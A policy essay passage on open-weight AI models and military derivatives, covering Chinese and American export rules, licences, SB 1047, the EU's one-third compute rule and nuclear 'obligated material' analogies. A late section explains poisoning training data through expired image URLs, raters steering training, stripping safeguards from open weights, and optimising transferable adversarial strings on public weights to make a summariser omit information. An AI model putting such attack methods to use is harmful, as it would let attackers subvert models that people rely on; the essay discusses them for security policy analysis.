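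### Beijing's limits on its own models

American controls do little if Chinese developers keep publishing comparable models, so their effect depends largely on whether Beijing also holds some back. In July 2026, Reuters reported that China's commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai (Zhipu's newer name) to discuss limiting foreign access to the most advanced models (carried by The Straits Times as *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models*, 2026). Two of the three anonymous sources said the talks covered open models as well as closed ones. They also said any limits might apply only to future models. Limits could not, in any case, recall weights that people abroad have already downloaded.

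A group of Chinese legal experts had proposed a more detailed plan at a round table in May. Developers of basic open-source tools would only have to file paperwork. More advanced technology would need a security review, and the most sensitive models could not be released publicly or could be used only within China. An official journal of the Supreme People's Court printed a summary, but the government had not adopted the proposal.

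On 16 October the Chinese government published a draft revision of its export catalogue, adding 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and solar power. It would prohibit exports of 14 and restrict the other 26, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). The commerce ministry described the revision as routine. Twenty-three of the entries concern AI. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers the overseas deployment of models that contain restricted technology, but not access through an online interface.

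The Chinese draft leaves online access alone and focuses on the transfer of the technology itself. The Commerce Department did almost the reverse to Anthropic when it restricted foreigners' access to models whose weights stayed with the company. The Chinese approach fits the argument about irrevocability better, because a company can cut off an online customer at any time.

So far the Chinese government seems to prefer registration to a ban. A social media account linked to the state broadcaster announced on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026), on the site ChinaTechNews. Registration lets the government object before a release.

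Limits of this kind would affect foreign armies and governments that build on Chinese models. Those users could keep the versions they already have but might not get the next ones. The limits would not hold back the PLA, which could still use a model that Beijing had reserved for use inside China.

### The case for releasing anyway

In response to the ChatBIT reports, Meta's director of public policy, Molly Montgomery, told Reuters that any use of Meta's models by the PLA was unauthorised and broke the company's acceptable use policy. Meta also argued that one outdated American open model was irrelevant when China was investing more than a trillion dollars to overtake the United States in AI.

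The first argument implies that Meta could not enforce its rules, only say that the PLA had broken them. The second depends on how much ChatBIT's makers gained from Llama, which the trillion-dollar figure does little to settle. The figure is also hard to reconcile with the estimates of Chinese spending that Luong cites: less than $40 billion in 2025 for the country's main cloud companies, and $98 billion for a broader measure. Meta's figure must cover many years, or much besides data centres.

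That July, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had argued more broadly that keeping models closed would not keep them from China, because Chinese spies are skilled and weights fit on a thumb drive. He thought closed models would mostly disadvantage American start-ups and universities, which would not get the weights. The argument has some merit, but theft takes effort and may fail, while anyone can download a published model. A thief also gets only one version and has to steal again when the next one appears.

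The American government took a similar position under both recent presidents. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, another part of the Commerce Department, advised against restricting open weights for the time being. It recommended that the government judge them by the risk they added beyond closed models and existing technology, and gather evidence in case restrictions were later justified. The Diffusion Rule's exemption for open models followed six months later.

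The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 supported open models more strongly than the 2024 advice, which had mainly found too little evidence for restrictions. It argued that open models could become world standards in business and research, so the United States needed leading ones of its own. It left developers to decide whether to release their models.

The administration has mostly kept to that position. Its voluntary system for reviewing the cyber abilities of new models, completed in 2026, reportedly leaves out open-weight ones. The White House has not published the system or explained the omission. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggests that open-weight models were left out because a safety review means little when users can strip out the safeguards afterwards, and because the administration wants more American open models to compete with Chinese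 ones. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, has said the administration is "extremely interested" in ways to build them. ComplexDiscovery reported in 2026 that 77 companies and organisations had signed a letter asking Washington to avoid broad or premature restrictions on open weights.

The ease of removing safeguards is a reason to review open models early. A test showing that a model refuses dangerous requests means little once someone has removed the refusals, but reviewers could also measure what the model can do without them. For an open model, the last useful time to do this is before release.

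China's government has its own reasons for supporting openness. Luong describes a cycle in which cheap open models attract users, whose improvements attract more users. Open release also lets Chinese developers share methods while they are short of advanced chips, and it reduces the country's dependence on foreign technology. Luong leaves open whether China chose this approach or was forced into it by the shortage. The state supports it with measures including subsidised electricity and computing, and in August 2025 made adoption across the economy the centre of its AI policy.

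The House committees see a plan to make other countries dependent. They quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who described the approach as combining "low-cost technology exports" with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". They also point to new licences that require some large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. A company that had planned to build on each new release could find this expensive, though it could always stay with an older version. The committees still want American companies to release more open models, and the first group of recommendations in their report covers building an American alternative.

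### How much a foreign base adds

Whether it makes sense to release a model anyway depends on its marginal benefit to an army, which is how much more the army can do with it than with the best alternative. If the model scores q on some task and the best alternative scores a, the army gains q − a, or nothing if a is higher.

That difference probably mattered to Chinese researchers in early 2023, when LLaMA was much better than most models they could download and they could retrain it on modest equipment. But the lead did not last long. Tsinghua University and Zhipu released ChatGLM-6B in March 2023, and Alibaba released Qwen-7B in August and Qwen-72B in November. By the time the ChatBIT paper appeared in June 2024, the researchers could have used a Chinese model with more than five times as many weights as the LLaMA model they chose. They may have chosen LLaMA because they started early or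 because it was familiar, so their choice doesn't prove that they needed it.

Llama probably helped the PLA more by helping Chinese developers than by serving as the base for ChatBIT. The Beijing start-up 01.AI, for example, used Llama's architecture for its Yi models in 2023, though it trained its own weights. Comparing ChatBIT with a version built on Qwen would miss this benefit, because Qwen and its rivals might have been worse or come out later if Meta had published nothing.

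By 2026 the alternatives were much stronger. Luong reports that Moonshot's open Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's closed GPT-5.2 both scored 47 on a widely used index of general ability in January, while Kimi cost about a quarter as much to use. By that measure, a Chinese army office would have gained nothing even if OpenAI had published GPT-5.2's weights. An average over many tests can hide important differences, though, and GPT-5.2 may well have been better at particular military tasks. According to *China weighs open-weight AI's security risks against national tech innovation strategy* (Shen, 2026), Zhipu's GLM-5.2 had by early July become the first Chinese language model to rank among the world's top three on leading benchmarks. The PLA's purchasing notices now mostly name Chinese models, which is consistent with these results.

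So another American open model of about the same strength would probably add very little to what the PLA can do. That doesn't justify releasing every model, because the best closed American models are still ahead of the open ones, and publishing their weights would give the PLA something it lacks. The Diffusion Rule's moving threshold followed this logic, but counting training operations was a poor way to apply it. By Luong's figures, training xAI's Grok 4, the largest American model in the comparison, took 5 × 10²⁶ operations, about 33 times as many as Qwen3-Max, although the gap in ability between leading American and Chinese models was much narrower.

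The calculation is different for countries without strong models of their own. If American companies stopped publishing weights, a mid-sized army could use Qwen or GLM instead and lose little. If China also withheld its best models, that army would have to rely on older releases. An American company that then published a strong model would give that army a real advantage.

The marginal argument can justify a single company's decision to publish while others do the same, but it can't show that a joint restriction would be useless. Suppose three developers each publish an equally good model. Each can truthfully say that withdrawing its own would make no difference, because armies would switch to one of the other two. Yet if all three held back, those armies would lose a great deal. The argument also gives each developer a reason to wait for the others to hold back first.

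### Cyber ability in open models

The marginal argument has become harder to rely on as open models have improved at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to the House committees, an American developer reported in September 2026 that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete exploits on its own, at a level comparable to Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Mythos Preview was considered too dangerous for general release. The committees add that someone could remove the Zhipu model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing, and official American tests found it to be the most capable open model for cyber work so far.

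This changes little for the PLA, which has its own cyber forces and could presumably have obtained a Chinese company's model without a public release. The gain is larger for a small state or a criminal group with few skilled hackers. The committees cite reports that an attacker used an open-source Chinese tool with a DeepSeek model to break into several South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. Those reports show that attackers use such tools, but not how much the attacker would have achieved without one.

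Defenders can use the same models to find flaws in their own systems, and open weights let them do it without sending private code to anyone. But they need time, because a hospital may take months to install a fix that a software company wrote in a day. Anthropic gave a small group of American organisations a head start by giving them Mythos first. The five months before a comparable open model appeared also gave defenders time.

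A developer can weigh such a delay with simple arithmetic. Suppose waiting costs c per month in lost benefits, and t months of testing and repairs would prevent harm of size L with probability p. Waiting is worth it if

p × L > c × t

The potential loss, L, is smaller for an online service because the company can withdraw the model when something goes wrong. It can't withdraw open weights, so L includes all the harm people later do with their copies. But p, the probability that the release causes harm, falls if a rival is about to publish a similar model, since the harm would then happen anyway.

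For cyber attacks, the value of American restraint depends heavily on what Chinese developers publish. Mark Witzke, a researcher at the University of California San Diego, told Shen that Beijing may decide, as Washington has, that some of these models are too dangerous to release, especially openly. The October draft is a partial step in that direction. It would prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for finding vulnerabilities, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). But the final catalogue was still pending when Z.ai made the weights of GLM-5.3 public.

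## The view that obligations should travel with the weights

Nobody can recall a released model, but governments often impose duties on the owners of products that the makers no longer control. When the US Federal Aviation Administration finds a defect in a type of aircraft, it can order every owner in the country to fix it, including someone who bought the aircraft third-hand and refitted it. Supporters of lineage obligations want a similar rule for everyone who holds a derivative of an AI model.

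The best argument for this view is that other rules are too easy to escape. If a government's conditions on a base model lapsed whenever someone changed the weights, anyone could shed them with an afternoon's fine-tuning and keep nearly everything the original model could do. Rules that apply only to the base developer are also weak, because the developer loses control of the model on the day of release. A duty that followed the weights would require little of most people. An institute would test one base model, and the holders of its many derivatives would mainly need to know which model they had started from. A contractor in Virginia or a ministry in Warsaw would probably follow the rule, even though some armies would ignore it.

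A few licences already work this way. In 2022 the research project BigScience released its BLOOM model under a "responsible AI licence", which listed forbidden uses and required anyone who passed on a derivative to impose the same limits on the next user.

### What the licences require

Meta's *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy* forbids uses related to "Military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* keeps those words and adds references to American laws on biological and chemical weapons. Both policies list military use under activities that present a risk of death or injury, so a lawyer might argue that an army hospital drafting medical records with Llama poses no such risk. That argument would be much harder to make for an intelligence tool such as ChatBIT.

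The ban reaches derivatives through the licence agreement. For Llama 2, Meta (2023) requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include a copy of the agreement, which requires users to follow the use policy. In the Llama 3.2 licence, Meta also requires derivatives' names to start with "Llama". *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), a technical overview of that model family, notes that the naming rule for Llama 4 extends to models trained on Llama's outputs. Meta's terms therefore cover some distilled models too.

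The naming and notice rules apply only to people who distribute a model. An army that builds a derivative for its own use can conceal which model it started from without breaking those rules, so the only restriction it would violate is the ban on military use.

The first LLaMA's non-commercial research licence also ruled out military purposes. Llama 2's licence allowed commercial use by anyone who accepted its terms, though companies with more than 700 million monthly users had to ask for a separate licence. ChatBIT's base model is disputed. Meta had forbidden the project in either case, but which model the team used could matter in court. Someone who downloads Llama 2 from Meta agrees to a contract. If the ChatBIT team used a leaked copy of the first LLaMA, its members may never have agreed to Meta's terms, in which case Meta would have to rely on copyright alone.

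Meta has since made exceptions for friendly governments. *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (Clegg, 2024) announced the first, for the US government. Meta gave Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand the same permission in November 2024, and added France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, and NATO and EU institutions in September 2025. The Llama 4 policy, released between those two announcements, still contains the general ban on military use, so the exceptions are not in the document that accompanies the model. A Japanese contractor who received a derivative with all the right files would read that military use was forbidden.

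The timing of Defense Llama suggests that the ban mattered to some users, since a large American contractor has good reason to want permission first. But whether the licence lets an army use the model now effectively depends on its country's relations with the United States, which makes the licence harder to present as a rule that every state should respect.

Most of the important Chinese models have no such ban. *Beyond Adjacent Layers* (2026), a paper on model compression, lists the Qwen3 family under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that permits any use. In December 2024, DeepSeek did forbid military use in its licence for the original V3, and it required any derivative to carry the same restriction. A month later it released R1 under the MIT licence, which has no limits on use, and in March 2025 it used the MIT licence for an updated V3.

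| Model | Military use | Terms for people who distribute a derivative |
|---|---|---|
| First LLaMA (2023) | Forbidden | Non-commercial research only |
| Llama 2 to Llama 4 | Forbidden, except for the US and some allies | Include the agreement and a notice; later versions also require "Llama" in the name |
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | Forbidden | Impose the same limits on the next user |
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | Allowed | Keep the copyright notice |
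| Qwen3 (2025) | Allowed | Keep the notices and mark changed files |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | Allowed | Keep the notice; products with over 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must display the model's name |

An army that builds on Qwen3 therefore breaks no agreement with Alibaba. Most new derivatives are now built on Chinese models, and the PLA's recent purchasing notices mostly name Chinese models, so even perfect enforcement of Llama's terms would affect only a small part of what armies are likely to build.

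### Suing an army

Licences can be enforced between companies in the same legal system. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an Italian case about an old open-source software licence. The Court of Milan held that a company that broke the licence's conditions lost the licence retroactively, so its commercial distribution became infringement.

A foreign army has much stronger defences. The Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976 gives it immunity in American courts, with exceptions that include commercial activity sufficiently connected to the United States and cases where the state has waived its immunity. Meta could argue that downloading software under a licence is commercial because any company might do it, and that accepting Llama 2's terms, which name California courts, waived immunity. China's Academy of Military Science could answer that building an intelligence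 tool is an act of state, and that a researcher can't waive China's immunity by accepting a licence online. Even if Meta won, the 1976 law protects a foreign state's property from seizure if it is under military control and in use for military activity. That would probably cover the computers running the model.

A developer would also struggle to stop its own government from using its model. When a US agency uses a copyrighted work without permission, federal law lets the owner sue for compensation but not for an order to stop. If Meta withdrew its permission and the Pentagon kept using Llama, Meta could get money at most from a copyright claim.

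It is also unclear whether anyone holds copyright in weights. American copyright requires a human author, but a training algorithm sets the weights. Meta could reply that its engineers chose the data, design and training settings, and that the weights result from those choices much as a photograph results from a photographer's.

A licence can reliably follow the weights only if copyright protects them. Copyright binds even a person who got the file from a stranger, whereas a contract binds only the people who agreed to it. Without copyright, Meta could sue someone who accepted its terms and then uploaded a derivative without them, but anyone who obtained the derivative from that upload, directly or through others, might owe Meta nothing.

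### How licence terms get lost

People often drop licence terms, even when they have no secrets to protect. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) compared the licences of 320,065 pairs of parent and fine-tuned models on Hugging Face and found that they differed in about 15% of pairs. Most changes were from restrictive licences, such as those for Llama and Google's Gemma, to permissive ones. Gemma's terms require anyone who passes on a derivative to include the agreement, yet people who replaced Gemma's licence most often chose Apache 2.0 or MIT. The share of changed licences is probably higher among models with restrictive terms, because the sample includes many parents whose licences had few conditions to drop.

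The page describing a fine-tuned model was also, on average, about half as long as its parent's, and about 30% of derivatives had pages whose wording suggested that software had generated them. Someone tracing a fault back through such pages would have less information at each step.

Licence terms are lost more often when programmers build a model into an application. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, traced popular models into about 140,000 software projects. In 35.5% of the links between a model and a project, the project replaced restrictive terms with permissive ones. Licences written specifically for AI, which often limit use, kept their category in only 0.4% of cases. A 2026 study by Jewitt and colleagues, which used a different sample and followed chains from training data through models to applications, found a rate of 4.2%. That study included StarCoder,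 a programming model whose licence forbids certain uses. Of the 321 applications that used StarCoder and declared a licence, 314 had dropped its category of licence.

These studies compare licence labels, which is not quite the same as counting violations. An application's MIT label may cover only the programmer's own code, while the model inside it remains under its original terms. But a user who reads the label would not know that a restriction exists. An officer who installs such an application could unknowingly break the model's licence, and the model's developer would be unlikely to find out.

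### SB 1047 and derivatives

A statute can bind people who never agreed to a licence. California's vetoed SB 1047, reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), defined a "covered model" as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. A "covered model derivative" could be an unmodified copy, a copy changed without fine-tuning, a copy combined with other software, or a copy fine-tuned with fewer than 3 × 10²⁵ operations. A fine-tune at or above that threshold would have been a covered model itself, and its maker would have taken on a developer's duties.

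In both cases the fine-tuning also had to cost more than $10 million, and very few fine-tunes cost close to that much. Read literally, the definition left out cheaper fine-tunes unless they qualified in some other way, for example by being combined with other software.

The bill also put most of the responsibility on the base developer. The developer had to take reasonable care before release and, as far as it reasonably could, ensure that a derivative's actions could be traced to that derivative. The shutdown requirement covered only copies under the developer's control, which excluded any that an army had downloaded. People who made small derivatives had no comparable duties, although they are the people a lineage obligation would target.

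The bill would not have applied to an army, even one that trained its own covered model, because it regulated only developers who were "persons", which it defined as individuals, companies and other nongovernmental groups.

thezvi, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, reprinted the governor's explanation. Newsom objected that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. That criticism applies with particular force to military derivatives, which are often small and specialised. California's later law, SB 53 of 2025, has no separate category for derivatives, though it counts the computing that a developer spends on modifying an earlier model towards its threshold.

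### The EU's one-third rule

The EU's AI Act, which excludes systems for purely military use, puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model. The act does not specify when someone who modifies another company's model becomes a provider. In guidelines on the act, the European Commission (2025) decided that this should happen only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (roughly, the risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most advanced models). As a working test, it asks whether the computing used for the modification exceeds one third of the computing used to train the original:

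C(modification) > ⅓ × C(original)

If the modifier doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the Commission substitutes one third of 10²⁵ operations when the original model carries systemic risk, and one third of 10²³ otherwise.

The Commission chose a relative test because fine-tuning a larger model on the same data takes more computation. Under a single fixed limit, fine-tuning a model with 400 billion weights on a set of documents might make someone a provider, while fine-tuning a model with 4 billion weights on the same documents would not.

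A modifier who crosses the threshold must document the changes, adopt a copyright policy and summarise the new training data, but need not document the whole model again. If the original carries systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified version does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and assess the risks. This comes close to a lineage obligation, since the derivative takes its legal status from its base.

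But the threshold is so high that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The FAQ adds that the guidelines are not legally binding, although the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

ChatBIT shows how far a military fine-tune can be from the limit. Take its 100,000 dialogues at 500 tokens each again, but assume that the team trained on the whole set three times:

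100,000 × 500 × 3 = 1.5 × 10⁸ tokens

Fine-tuning leaves the number of weights unchanged, so dividing by LLaMA-13B's one trillion training tokens also gives roughly the share of computing:

1.5 × 10⁸ ÷ 10¹² = 0.00015, or 0.015%

The threshold is about 33%, more than 2,000 times higher. If the average dialogue had been ten times longer, the share would still have been 0.15%. At 500 tokens each, the team would have needed about 220 million dialogues to reach the threshold. A newer base model makes the threshold harder to reach because it is trained on more data. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, so the same dialogues would amount to 0.001%. Merging would never count under this test, whatever the merged model could do, because it involves no training.

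The job would also be cheap. The three passes would take about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, which a chip sustaining 10¹⁴ operations per second would finish in about 33 hours. Rented at $2 an hour, the chip would cost around $65, compared with the $10 million figure in SB 1047.

Both laws use the amount of computing to estimate how much a model has changed overall. That makes some sense for deciding who should write technical documentation, but it is a poor way to find military derivatives, because an army may want only a small change. Lawmakers could drop the threshold and require everyone who makes a derivative to name its base. Honest developers could comply quickly, but a government would still need a way to find undeclared derivatives.

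### Uranium and its plutonium

Nuclear suppliers have dealt with a similar problem for decades. When uranium fuel runs in a reactor, some of it turns into plutonium, which can be used in weapons. If the supplier's conditions covered only the original uranium, a buyer could use it to produce plutonium free of any conditions. Supply agreements therefore cover both, and officials call material under such conditions "obligated".

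*Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* (Kerr and Nikitin, 2026) describes the American terms for supplying nuclear material. A recipient without nuclear weapons must accept international inspections and may not use the material for any military purpose. It needs American consent to pass the material to another country or to reprocess it, which means chemically separating out the plutonium. If the recipient explodes a nuclear device, the United States can demand back the material it supplied and any plutonium made from that material.

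These rights extend to material produced abroad. The Federal Register's *Proposed Subsequent Arrangement* (2025) describes an American plan to let Australia send 186 used fuel assemblies from a research reactor near Sydney to France for reprocessing. The assemblies contained about 425 kilograms of uranium and 4,000.63 grams of plutonium, both American-obligated. Although the plutonium had formed inside the Australian reactor, the Energy Department had to approve its transfer and report to Congress first. Officials also set out what could be done with the plutonium in France, where it was to go into fuel for civilian power stations.

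Uranium from different countries gets mixed during processing, and its atoms are interchangeable. *Appendix C*, from Australia's foreign affairs department (DFAT), explains that governments therefore track quantities rather than individual atoms. If a plant mixes 20 tonnes of Australian-obligated uranium with 80 tonnes of other uranium, one fifth of the resulting material counts as Australian-obligated. The department applies the same obligations to plutonium that a reactor makes from the uranium, according to its *Safeguards on Australian Uranium Exports*.

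A fairly small power can bind a much larger one by attaching obligations to the material it supplies. The American nuclear regulator's rule, *Restrictions on the use of Australian-obligated source material*, bars people in the United States from using Australian-obligated uranium for military purposes. The American government also sends its partners periodic inventories, and the regulator has to track any material produced using obligated material, as the Federal Register (2003) explained. However, Australia's terms apply only to a certain quantity of uranium, so the United States can still use other uranium in its weapons programme.

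Companies sometimes exchange obligations on paper to avoid moving the material, and this has caused problems in the accounts. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that some facilities had carried negative balances for extended periods because they exchanged more material than they physically had. The Parliament of Australia's *Obligation Exchanges* reports that in 1988 the German magazine *Der Spiegel* alleged that the German firm Nukem and Euratom, Europe's nuclear agency, had swapped national labels to avoid Australia's conditions.

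A worse failure came in 1974, when India tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied. India had promised peaceful use and called the explosion peaceful. Canada could not get the plutonium back, but it stopped supplying India. In 1978 the US Congress tightened US export terms, requiring recipients without nuclear weapons to accept inspections of all their nuclear activities.

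### Why weights are harder to track than uranium

When Australia sends four kilograms of plutonium to France, Australia has four kilograms less, so accountants can compare the two countries' inventories and look for discrepancies. When someone sends a copy of a model, they still have the original, so their inventory doesn't shrink. Counting copies would require a record of every download and later transfer, including those by memory stick.

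The rule for mixtures also fails. The merge settings an engineer chooses don't show what percentage of the merged model's behaviour is "Llama-obligated", because a small share of the weights may determine whether the model refuses a request. A lawmaker would probably have to apply the obligations to any model descended from Llama, and they would then accumulate each time someone merged models with different ancestors.

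Obligations on model weights would be harder to enforce than obligations on nuclear material. Inspectors can measure radiation, weigh containers and put seals on doors, but weights fit on an ordinary disk in any building, and no international agency has the right to look for them. A nuclear supplier can also withhold fresh fuel, which a power reactor needs every year or two, while a downloaded model can run for decades without any contact with its developer.

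### American export rules for foreign products

American export law offers a second precedent. Under its de minimis rule, a product made abroad can need an American licence if controlled American parts account for too much of its value. The limit is 25% for most destinations and 10% for embargoed countries such as Iran, though some sensitive goods have no minimum. A $100,000 foreign radar with $30,000 of controlled American parts would exceed the 25% limit.

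For a derivative of Llama, the same calculation gives zero. Published weights are excluded from the regulations, so they do not count as controlled content, and they are also free. The government could remove the exclusion and assign a value to the base model, perhaps based on its training cost, but it would then have to decide how to divide that cost among the many copies.

The foreign direct product rule can cover a product with no American parts if it is made with certain American technology or equipment. In 2020 the Commerce Department used the rule to cut Huawei off from chips made abroad with American tools, and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC stopped supplying Huawei that September. In 2023 the disk-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for selling drives to Huawei in breach of the rule.

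Lawmakers could write a rule, modeled on the foreign direct product rule, that treats a fine-tuned model as a direct product of its base. The AI Diffusion Rule took a step in this direction for closed models trained on American chips. But the foreign direct product rule works on hardware makers such as TSMC and Seagate because there are few of them and they depend on the United States. TSMC keeps buying American machines, parts and servicing, and Seagate sells heavily in the American market. A similar rule for models would be harder to enforce against a PLA unit that has already downloaded Llama, because the unit needs nothing more from Meta.

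The rule does not always work even for chips. In 2024, analysts took apart one of Huawei's AI processors and found silicon that TSMC had made, apparently for another Chinese customer. A laboratory could identify the manufacturer from the chip itself, but an enforcement agency would have to obtain a military model before it could compare it with the base model.

### Updates, chips and cloud services as leverage

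Supporters of lineage obligations can reply that armies that already have the weights still need outside suppliers. Those suppliers could withhold the next model, more chips or cloud access from any state that broke the rules.

Withholding model updates is the developer's weakest form of leverage, because it requires giving up open release. If Meta posts a new model for everyone, it can't withhold it from one army. It could give the model only to governments that accept obligations that travel with the weights, but then the model would be closed to everyone else. Withholding updates would also work only against countries with no equally good alternative, which excludes China and, as long as Chinese developers publish their models freely, most countries friendly to China.

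Warnings about faults might work better as an incentive. A developer could offer early technical help to governments that registered their derivatives. But it would have to keep details of the faults from everyone else, including hospitals and companies that had never registered, because an army could read published details without registering.

Chips are more promising because they are physical goods, few companies make the best ones, and buyers need new ones every few years. An export licence could require the buyer to declare which base models it runs. This requirement would have the most leverage over the largest models, which need many chips. Stored at four bits per weight, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights would take up 1.4 terabytes, so holding them in memory would take eighteen Nvidia H100 chips with 80 gigabytes each. A compressed 13-billion-weight model will run on a good gaming graphics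 card, which no government is likely to ration for this purpose.

Chinese buyers also have other sources of chips. A PLA laboratory asked for sixteen H100s in May 2025 despite American controls, and one of the PLA's larger DeepSeek contractors mainly uses Huawei chips. A condition on chips would also apply to every model that ran on them, including models trained from scratch as well as derivatives of Llama or Qwen. It could require buyers to disclose a model's lineage, but that duty would come from the hardware sale rather than from the weights.

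Cloud companies can see who is renting a large number of chips and can suspend a customer within minutes, but they would be unlikely to notice a 33-hour job on a single chip. A customer using an open model can also copy the weights to its own servers and leave. In its May 2026 notice, the PLA asked from the start for models on a network without internet access.

Such obligations are easier to enforce on allied governments. The operators of the government systems that host Defense Llama can set conditions and check whether users follow them. A NATO ministry that buys American chips, rents an American cloud and wants Meta's permission has several reasons to name its base models if its suppliers ask. Those suppliers could require this in ordinary contracts without settling who owns the weights.

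## The view that the state building or buying a derivative should answer for its ancestry

Some people think an army or ministry should find out which models a derivative descends from before relying on it, and take responsibility for choosing them. A NATO ministry might name its base models because a supplier asks, but it also has its own reasons to know them. It holds the derivative, so its engineers can read the weights, test the model on secret data, go through the contractor's records and switch the system off. The original developers, such as Meta or Alibaba, can do none of this.

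Supporters disagree about which ancestors to avoid. Some distrust every commercial base model, including American ones. Others, who have had much more influence on American law, mainly distrust models from China.

### The case against any commercial base

Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, argue that armies may need to keep their AI systems entirely separate from commercial models. Khlaaf and West work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the big technology companies, and Whittaker runs the messaging service Signal. They complain that governments have focused on whether AI could help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, while armies were already adopting it for surveillance and finding targets. Rules that covered only models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations missed those uses, because almost no model was that large when the paper was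 written.

People who hold this view worry first about personal data. Commercial models learn from text and images about real people, some copied from websites and some bought from data brokers. A trained model retains some of this data, so an army that adapts the model, or an enemy with the same model, might use it to identify or profile someone. A 2024 American order restricts the sale of bulk personal data to hostile countries, but it doesn't cover models trained on such data.

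Khlaaf and colleagues point to Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, systems that Israel used to choose targets in Gaza with the help of personal data. None of the three is a general-purpose model like those Meta publishes. They show how badly targeting can go when it relies on faulty data about people, but not that the personal data a language model has memorized adds much. A large intelligence service can buy data brokers' records directly, and these are more complete and easier to search than what it could extract from Llama.

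The second worry, about security, is harder to answer. Many image collections used in training are lists of web addresses, some of which expire. An attacker can buy the expired addresses and put up new pictures, which the next developer to download the collection will train on. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, whose work *Mind the Gap* cites, calculated that an attacker with $60 could have controlled 0.01% of a collection of 400 million images, or 40,000 pictures. Companies also pay people to rate a model's answers and then train the model towards the answers the raters prefer, so a dishonest rater could push it in a harmful direction.

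Engineers of aircraft controls and weapons deal with such dangers through traceability, documenting every part and development step so that they can show nobody has tampered with the system. Nobody can do this for a commercial model whose training data and raters are unknown. An army that fine-tunes such a model can document the hundred thousand dialogues it used, but not the trillions of tokens the model was originally trained on.

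Attackers can also practise on public weights. Suppose an army uses a derivative of Llama to summarise foreign websites. An attacker can download Llama, add a string of characters to a web page and use the weights to calculate how each change to the string affects the summary. After many rounds, the attacker may find a string that makes Llama leave out a troop movement. The attacker then publishes the page, hoping the string also works on the army's model.

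In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues developed attack strings on Vicuna and similar open models, then tried them on closed ones. The strings got GPT-3.5 to answer most of the harmful requests, but worked on Claude 2 only about 2% of the time. Khlaaf and colleagues write that attackers can always construct attacks that transfer to all existing models, a stronger claim than these results support. Still, transfer should be easier when the target is a fine-tune of the model the attacker practised on. An army therefore has a decent security reason to hide which base model it used, and would probably cite that reason against any duty to declare lineage.

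*Mind the Gap* is also too dismissive of limits on publishing weights. It calls discussion of them futile because attackers can extract parameters and training data from a closed model by querying it. But in one of the papers it cites for this, also by Carlini and colleagues, the attack recovered only a single layer of the OpenAI models. That gives an attacker far less to work with than downloading every weight.

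### Cost, capability and the web

The remedy in *Mind the Gap* is more cautious than its diagnosis. It recommends that governments require traceability for all military AI and assess whether they can develop models solely for military use, without commercial sources. It acknowledges that such models would still make mistakes and could reveal training data in their answers. In 2025, Khlaaf and West went further, arguing that nuclear and defence engineers already work to established limits on acceptable risk and that AI companies were using talk of an arms race to get governments to accept weaker limits.

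One objection is that separate models would cost more and do less. On the assumptions used earlier, renting the computing to fine-tune ChatBIT would have cost about $65. At the same rates, the 7.8 × 10²² operations used to train LLaMA-13B would cost about $430,000, and the 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations estimated for Qwen3-Max about $83 million. Staff, data and failed experiments would add a lot to both figures. The Pentagon could afford either, but Kazakhstan's army would struggle to justify the larger sum for a model that might still be worse than one it could download for free.

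How much this matters depends on the task. Khlaaf and colleagues note that narrow models may outperform general ones, so a small model trained on an army's own footage may be better at spotting vehicles. But drafting reports, translating and writing software require broad knowledge of language, which nobody has found a way to teach a model without an enormous amount of text.

Web text is a problem for the whole proposal, because an army that trains its own language model will almost certainly use it too. No ministry has trillions of tokens of its own. The army will then take in much of the same personal data and some of the same poisoned pages as Meta did. It would know which pages it used and could vet its raters, which is a real improvement in traceability, but it would have far less experience than Meta in filtering the data.

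### DeepSeek and the American defence act

Congress chose a narrower approach in the defence act for 2026, which became law in December 2025 (AGORA, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*). Within 30 days, the Secretary of Defense had to remove "covered" AI from the department's systems and devices, and contractors had to stop using it in their work for the department.

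"Covered AI" means anything developed by DeepSeek or by High Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund behind DeepSeek. It also includes the products of any entity that High Flyer owns, funds or supports, or in which it directly or indirectly holds a stake of at least 20%.

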